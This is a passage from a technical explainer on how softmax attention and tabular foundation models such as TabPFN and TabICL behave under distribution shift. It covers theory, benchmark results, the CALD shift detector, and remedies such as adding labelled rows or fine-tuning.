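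Models with this function made fewer errors on sequences with extreme values and on sequences of up to 200 numbers. Neither dividing the scores by a fixed or learned temperature nor using the sparse alternatives to the softmax that were tested brought consistent improvement. In a language model with 114 million parameters, the new function lowered perplexity from 21.86 to 19.73 on text similar to the training data and from 24.58 to 22.07 on Wikipedia. The model with the new function also scored higher on a range of standard benchmarks, but the differences are hard to interpret because the baseline was so weak on several of them, scoring 38% on a set of yes-or-no questions. Models with the new function still performed poorly when both the inputs and the functions to be inferred differed greatly from those in training.

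Slower growth also has a drawback in large reference sets. A softmax needs a score of 10.5 to give one item 90% of the weight among 4,096 when the others score zero. With $p = 2$ and $b = 1$, the new function needs a score of about 191.

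## What happens on unfamiliar inputs

Unfamiliar inputs can make the similarity function itself unreliable, because it was fitted only to the training inputs. A larger reference set, by contrast, can dilute a match but doesn't change which items count as similar. If both the reference set and the query are unfamiliar, the function may be unable to tell the items apart. If only the query is unfamiliar, the function may still work well, but the reference set may contain nothing similar to the query.

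### A layer trained on a few directions

*Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly how a single softmax attention layer behaves on a new task. In training, every input is one of $K$ fixed vectors, $v_1, \dots, v_K$, called *features*, which have unit length and are at right angles to one another. In each prompt, a new linear function gives their labels, without noise. Every prompt contains each feature equally often, and the query is also one of the features, so the layer only has to find the exact copies of the query in the reference set, which have the right label.

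As in the layer that Li and colleagues analysed, training changes only a single matrix, here called $Q$, which gives the key $x_i$ the score $x_i^\top Q\,x_q$ for the query $x_q$. Starting from $Q = 0$, gradient descent raises each feature's score against itself to some level $a$ and lowers its score against every other feature to $-a/(K-1)$. Deng and colleagues then replace the features with $K$ new ones, also of unit length and at right angles, and prove a formula for all the scores among them. On any pair of vectors, the trained layer acts as if

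$$Q = \frac{K a}{K-1}\left(VV^\top - \bar{v}\bar{v}^\top\right),$$

where the columns of $V$ are the training features and $\bar{v} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}\sum_i v_i$ is their mean, scaled to unit length.

The matrix $VV^\top$ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the span of the training features and removes the rest. This is because each gradient step adds only products of training inputs to $Q$, so $Q$ stays at zero in any direction that no training input contained. The second term removes one more direction, $\bar{v}$, which lies inside that span. Each key scores $a$ with one of the $K$ training queries and $-a/(K-1)$ with each of the others, so its scores sum to zero. Since $\bar{v}$ is proportional to the sum of those queries, it scores zero against every key.

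If the new features are all orthogonal to the training features, every score is zero, so each feature gets a weight of $1/K$ and the prediction is the plain average of the labels. The expected squared error is then $(K-1)/K$, compared with 1 for always answering zero. With four features it is 0.75, and this small advantage exists only because the average includes the right label. Deng and colleagues' error for each feature is $(K-1)/(2K^2)$, because they halve the squared error and multiply it by the $1/K$ chance that this feature is the query.

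A query equal to $\bar{v}$ has the same problem, even though the layer has learned about the space around it. The table shows a layer with two training features, $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$, trained until the right label gets 90% of the weight. Each query's own copy is in the reference set, along with one other feature at right angles to it:

| Query | Score against its own copy | Score against the other feature | Weight on the right label |
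|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, a training feature | 1.10 | −1.10 | 0.90 |
| $(0.71, -0.71, 0, 0)$ | 2.20 | 0 | 0.90 |
| $(0.71, 0.71, 0, 0)$, equal to $\bar{v}$ | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The second and third queries are equally far from the training features, but the layer handles one perfectly well and the other no better than chance. Distance from the training data is therefore a poor guide to the error. The error also depends on which contrasts the training task required, and this task did not require the layer to recognise what its features had in common.

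By contrast, Li and colleagues' training inputs covered every direction, so their nearest-neighbour guarantee could extend to other distributions on the same sphere. Deng and colleagues' result also depends on the weights starting at zero. With random initial weights, the unfamiliar directions would keep arbitrary scores, which would be no more useful than zeros.

### Partly familiar features

Few real inputs are completely orthogonal to everything in the training data. Suppose each new feature is a training feature turned by some angle into a dimension of its own that training never used. By the formula, all the scores then shrink by the squared cosine of the angle. With four features and the stopping threshold from Deng and colleagues' simulations, this gives:

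| Angle | Weight on the right label | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 30° | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| 45° | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 60° | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 90° | 0.25 | 0.75 |

At 45°, the error is already ten times its original size, although the layer still ranks the items correctly. Its attention is not sharp enough, so multiplying the scores by a constant would help at any angle below 90° but have no effect at 90°.

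Beyond 90°, the error falls again. At 180°, every new feature is a training feature with its sign reversed. Queries and keys both change sign, so their products stay the same and the layer works as well as it did in training.

### Fine-tuning on the new features

Deng and colleagues prove that continuing to train on the new features reduces the error on them to the original threshold, assuming each new feature $u_k$ overlaps only with its own counterpart $v_k$. They write this overlap as $\gamma_k = v_k \cdot u_k$, which lies between −1 and 1.

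They then ask what happens to the old features, since the same matrix $Q$ serves both. *Forgetting* is the increase in the error on the old features. Fine-tuning raises the score of each new feature against itself by some amount $\Delta_k$ and lowers its score against each other new feature $u_n$ by some amount $\Lambda_{nk}$. The scores among the old features change as follows:

- The score of $v_k$ against itself rises by $\gamma_k^2\,\Delta_k$, which is never negative.
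- The score of $v_n$ against $v_k$ falls by $\gamma_k\gamma_n\,\Lambda_{nk}$, which is negative if the two overlaps have opposite signs.

Opposite signs therefore make the old pair harder to separate. Suppose $u_1 = v_1$ and $u_2 = -v_2$. To separate the new pair, training has to lower the score of $u_2$ against $u_1$. That score is the negative of the score of $v_2$ against $v_1$, so lowering it raises the old pair's score.

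In simulations with two features, Deng and colleagues kept $\gamma_1$ at 1 and varied $\gamma_2$. Performance on the old features got worse when $\gamma_2$ was close to −1 and improved when it was positive or slightly negative. When $\gamma_2$ is between −1 and 0, performance on the second old feature drops, but a larger gain on the first can outweigh the loss. If all the overlaps are zero, the formulas predict no change in the old scores, because fine-tuning changes only directions that the old features do not use.

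A standard one-layer transformer only partly matched this account. It improved on the old features at an overlap of 0 and got worse at −0.75, but also at 0.75, where the simplified layer had improved. The proof covers one matrix trained from zero, with the value matrix fixed, and a full transformer has other parts that fine-tuning can disturb.

### Deeper networks and text

Deng and colleagues also rotated the inputs of small transformers with 16-dimensional vectors and varied the number of layers. In some runs the error rose steadily with the angle up to 180°, while in others it rose and fell twice. They explain the second pattern by the squared cosine, which returns to its starting value when a feature changes sign.

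They found the same two patterns in BERT when it judged whether two sentences mean the same thing. They rotated 256 of the 768 components of its internal vectors just before the last layer, choosing the components with either the most or the least distinctive weights in the final classifier.

In a test of a natural shift, BERT was trained on pairs of sentences from fiction to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. It was then tested on pairs from government documents, telephone conversations, travel guides and the magazine *Slate*, with groups of examples sorted by how closely each group resembled the average fiction example. As the resemblance fell, the error rose in three of the four genres and fluctuated in travel guides. On a separate collection of sentence pairs that differed more from fiction, the error fell, rose and fell again.

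The BERT experiments only weakly support the theorem. BERT classified each pair of sentences from its weights, with no labelled examples in the input, so these tests involve no reference set. The theory also allows both steadily rising and repeatedly changing curves, depending on the direction of the shift, so it is easy to match to an observed curve afterwards.

### Nine tabular models on shifted data

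Tabular foundation models learn from far more varied inputs than a list of $K$ vectors, so their similarity function is less likely to fail completely. But Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that the reference rows and queries in each synthetic pretraining table come from the same process. During pretraining, the model therefore never has to predict for a query that comes from a different process.

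Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, measured the effect on nine models: four versions of TabPFN, two of TabICL, Mitra, LimiX and Google's TabFM. They used three datasets from TableShift, a benchmark of tables with a built-in shift. Each model received labelled rows from one population as its reference set, then predicted for new rows from the same population and for rows from another:

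| Dataset | Prediction | How the shifted rows differ | Reference rows | Ordinary test rows | Shifted test rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | Whether a borrower repays a home equity loan | Share of borrowers who repay | 2,220 | 278 | 6,914 |
| Childhood Lead | Whether a child has high blood lead | Household poverty | 11,807 | 1,476 | 11,466 |
| Voting | Whether a person votes | Southern US states instead of the rest | 37,548 | 4,694 | 23,103 |

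All the models ran with default settings, no fine-tuning, and five random seeds. They were scored by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TabFM and LimiX required too much compute to run on Voting.

Loza and colleagues report that scores fell by 0.003 to 0.060 from ordinary to shifted rows. They fell most on Childhood Lead and least on Voting, even though the shifted Voting rows came from a different part of the country. On ordinary Voting rows, every model except Mitra scored between 0.88 and 0.90, so even a drop of 0.060 would leave those models far above chance.

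Models that did better on ordinary rows also tended to do better on shifted rows, but their scores dropped about as much as those of other models. A user who picks the model with the best ordinary score will therefore usually get the best one for shifted data too.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret, partly because HELOC has only 278 ordinary test rows. With that few rows, a ROC-AUC of about 0.72 has a sampling error of roughly 0.03, even if the two classes are equally common, and many of the reported gaps are no larger than that. Pure label shift also leaves ROC-AUC unchanged for a fixed scoring rule, because ROC-AUC compares cases from one class with cases from the other and ignores how common each class is. A real drop on HELOC would therefore mean that the borrowers within each class had changed too.

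The new population may also be harder to predict for any method. The study did not test a model given reference rows from the poorer households, which would show how much of the drop on Childhood Lead a better reference set could recover. It also did not run tree-based models, so the results don't establish whether lookup in a table is more fragile than other methods. According to the text, no model matched its ordinary score on any dataset, but some of the plotted gaps are negative, which would mean slight improvements.

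### Which models learned from real tables

Loza and colleagues also compared models by their pretraining data. They classed all four TabPFN versions and TabFM as pretrained on real tables, TabICL, TabICLv2 and LimiX as pretrained on synthetic ones, and Mitra as pretrained on a mix. The average drop was about 0.019 for the real group, 0.012 for the synthetic group and 0.015 for the mixed group. They concluded that pretraining on real data raises scores but does not make models more robust.

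The grouping does not match what is known about the models' training data. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3 was trained only on synthetic tables. Loza and colleagues themselves write that TabFM was trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets. Nguyen and colleagues describe the TabPFN line, including version 2.5, as trained on millions of synthetic datasets, and *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026) describes TabPFN in the same way.

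At least two of the five models in the "real" group therefore belong in the synthetic one, and probably most of them do. The comparison is then between the TabPFN family and TabFM and a few other models that also differ in architecture and size, so it provides no evidence about real versus synthetic pretraining. This doesn't affect each model's measured scores or the finding that better models do not have smaller drops.

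*Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* suggests that training across many causal structures could help TabPFN under covariate shift. The drops in Loza and colleagues' tests show that such training does not remove the problem. The tests did not include a comparable model trained on less varied data, so they cannot show whether the training reduces the problem.

### Weights that always add up to one

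A softmax lookup does not directly show when a query is far from everything in the reference set. The estate agent's list has sales of 50, 60 and 90 square metres, and a client wants a price for a villa of 400. With a Gaussian kernel and a bandwidth of 10 square metres, the similarity of the villa to the 90-square-metre flat is about $10^{-209}$, and the other two similarities are far smaller. The lookup divides each similarity by the sum of all three, so the 90-square-metre flat gets practically 100% of the weight and the villa gets that flat's price, €380,000.

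For the 62-square-metre flat, the three similarities added up to about 1.49 before the division. This sum distinguishes a well-supported prediction from a baseless one, but the softmax discards it when it normalizes the weights. From the weights alone, the villa's prediction would look more decisive than the small flat's, whose best match got 65.9%.

Flat weights aren't a clear sign of an unfamiliar input either. Deng and colleagues' layer spreads its attention evenly when it cannot compare the items, but a good lookup also does this when many items are equally relevant. In classification, equal weights reproduce the class proportions in the reference set. If 90% of the patients in the set are healthy, equal weights give a patient unlike any of them a 90% probability of being healthy.

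Nguyen and colleagues argue that we should expect flattening far from the reference set. If no reference row is especially similar to the query, all the scores are about equal and the layer returns the average of the whole table, so every distant query gets the same prediction. They build on a theorem by Nagler for networks with one attention layer and describe the result as a limiting case, because TabPFN and TabICL have many layers and real shifts are less extreme.

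The argument also needs the scores to be nearly equal, which is the case when the query is unfamiliar in a direction that the similarity function ignores. If the query is unusually large along a learned direction, attention sharpens, as it generally does for queries with a large norm. The villa's weights sharpen too, even though the Gaussian kernel measures distance.

A model can retain information about how well a query matches the reference set if it can put attention weight outside that set. In Qwen3-4B, attention that doesn't go to matching labels goes to the first token of the prompt. TabPFN-3's decoder can't do this because it averages only over the reference rows. A developer could still record the sum of the similarities before normalisation if the kernel measures distance. With dot products, a query vector with a large norm can have a large sum even if the query is irrelevant.

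### Detecting a harmful shift

Nguyen and colleagues built a detector for tabular models, called CALD, that needs no labels for the new rows. It works on a batch of 128 new rows:

1. Set aside some labelled rows from the familiar population, called *anchors*, that are not in the reference set.
2. Record the model's predictions for the new batch.
3. Adjust the model's decoder for 50 steps with two aims: to predict the anchors' labels correctly and to contradict the recorded predictions on the batch.
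4. Measure the loss on the anchors, then restore the original decoder.

If the new rows resemble the anchors, the decoder cannot change its answers for the batch without also spoiling its answers for similar anchors, so the anchor loss stays high. If the new rows lie elsewhere in the model's vector space, the decoder can change its answers there with little effect on the anchors, and the anchor loss drops. An unusually low loss therefore suggests that the rows are unfamiliar. For comparison, CALD first runs the procedure on 50 batches from the familiar population, and it raises an alarm if the new loss is among the lowest 5%.

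When there is no shift, this design limits false alarms to about 7% if the user fixes all the settings beforehand. The main published results do not meet that condition, because Nguyen and colleagues used data they knew to be shifted to help choose the learning rate for each dataset. They report that a single fixed rate detected shifts about as well on average.

They tested CALD with TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2 on 14 datasets. Seven were ordinary tables, such as hospital readmissions and loan defaults, and seven consisted of images or texts that another network had turned into vectors. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which was the case for seven datasets:

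| Harmful shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Detection rate, TabPFN | Detection rate, TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (online comments) | 7.4 | 100% | 99% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | 8.9 | 19% | 100% |
| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 11.6 | 46% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 (photographs) | 12.4 | 100% | 99% |
| UCI Heart Disease | 15.6 | 71% | 71% |
| PACS (pictures in several styles) | 27.9 | 100% | 100% |
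| Covertype (forest types) | 83.5 | 100% | 100% |

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that TabICL's decoder does better on tissue images and birds because it is about ten times the size of TabPFN's. The signal depends on how freely the decoder can change its answers for one group of rows without affecting another, and a smaller decoder can do this less freely.

The other seven datasets had a shift but no comparable loss of accuracy, and there a good detector should stay silent. Averaging each method's published rates over the seven datasets in each group gives:

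| Method | Harmful shifts detected | False alarms on the other shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| The model's highest class probability | 95% | 55% |
| Distance to the nearest neighbours | 86% | 86% |
| GradOrth, a score based on gradients | 76% | 36% |

With TabICL, CALD has the best balance of the five methods. The model's own highest class probability comes close without any fine-tuning. So the final probabilities of a many-layered model can give some warning, even though each softmax inside it discards information about how poor its matches were. Distance to the nearest neighbours restores that information, but it flags nearly every input as unfamiliar.

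The false alarm rates overstate the problem for a user who cares about small losses. On the Bank Marketing data, accuracy fell by 4.4 points, just under the limit, and CALD raised an alarm almost every time. On the Adult Income data, accuracy was 9.4 points higher on the shifted rows, and CALD raised no alarm.

Some false alarms are unavoidable for any detector that looks only at the inputs. Let $p_0$ be the familiar distribution, $p_1$ the new one, $r = p_1/p_0$ their ratio for a given input and label, and $\ell$ a function that is 1 where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right. Nguyen and colleagues show that the drop in accuracy is

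$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[(r - 1)\,\ell\right].$$

A change in the inputs affects accuracy only if it changes the share of cases the model gets wrong. If a table of flats contains many more two-bedroom flats and fewer one-bedroom flats than before, but the model predicts both equally well, its accuracy stays the same. Without labels, a detector cannot identify the model's errors, so it cannot distinguish this shift from a harmful one with certainty.

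The theory behind CALD is also narrower than its results. It guarantees a lower anchor loss only when the shift is so large that new and familiar rows hardly overlap. Nguyen and colleagues estimated this condition on ten benchmarks, and none satisfied it. They then measured the underlying effect directly and found that the two aims conflicted more on familiar rows than on shifted ones in nine of the ten benchmarks.

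### Shifts that need new labels

Concept shift is the clearest example of a change that input-based detection misses. If prices rise while the flats on the market stay the same, no test on the inputs can detect the change, and it can be found only from new sales.

Nguyen and colleagues also exclude pure label shift from CALD's scope, a limit that comes more from the method than from the problem. When a disease becomes more common, its symptoms do too, so the mix of inputs changes and a detector could in principle pick up the change. But it could not tell from the inputs alone whether the disease had spread or a different illness with similar symptoms had appeared. They also leave out new classes, deliberately manipulated inputs and errors such as a column in the wrong unit.

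### What new labelled examples can repair

Adding labelled rows from the target population fills gaps in the reference set without changing the model's weights. If the agent adds a few sales of large villas, the next villa has similar sales to match, and the lookup can return prices up to the highest of those sales. New rows also provide current labels, which are the only way to correct for concept shift.

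Old rows can limit the effect of this repair. Suppose the list has 1,000 old sales and the agent adds 50 new ones at prices 20% higher for the same kinds of flat. If old and new sales are equally similar to the query, the predicted price rises by only about 1%, because the new sales get 50/1,050 of the weight. The agent has to remove the outdated sales or add a date column, which could give the new sales more weight if the model has learned to treat recent rows as more similar.

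Label shift needs fewer new labels, because only the class proportions have changed. If 10% of the patients in the reference table are ill and the rate in the new population is 30%, a new patient should get a probability of illness of about 49% when 20% of the similar patients in the table are ill. A small labelled sample is enough to estimate the new rate, and the clinic can then correct the probabilities or reweight the table.

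Adding examples cannot fix a similarity function that does not represent the relevant feature. In Deng and colleagues' setting, the error stays at $(K-1)/K$ no matter how many exact copies of the query, with the correct label, the prompt includes. The same holds for a direction that a layer has learned to ignore, as in the experiments of Collins and colleagues, and for rules such as word parity that Qwen3-4B's keys do not encode. Fixing these cases requires changing the weights or the inputs, for example by adding a column that contains the feature.

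A user can often tell the two problems apart by holding back some of the new labelled rows. If adding the rest to the reference set restores accuracy on the held-back rows, the old set lacked coverage or had outdated labels. If accuracy stays low and a model fitted from scratch to the new rows does better, the similarity function is probably the problem. If the newly fitted model also does badly, the labels may be hard to predict, or there may be too few new rows.

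Fine-tuning can then change the similarity function, but it risks the forgetting described above. Deng and colleagues suggest choosing or weighting the fine-tuning data by their similarity to the original data, because larger shifts caused more forgetting in their tests. The risk matters less if the user can keep the original weights for the old population and use the fine-tuned ones only for the new one.

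Pretraining a model to handle shift has worked less well so far. Drift-Resilient TabPFN was pretrained on synthetic tables in which the causal relationships change over time. On the 14 datasets of Nguyen and colleagues, its accuracy on shifted rows was on average 1.4 points lower than the ordinary model's, and 2.2 points lower on the harmful shifts. Several of those datasets involve changes in image style or background, which have little to do with gradual change over time, so a model prepared for one kind of shift can do worse than an ordinary model under another.
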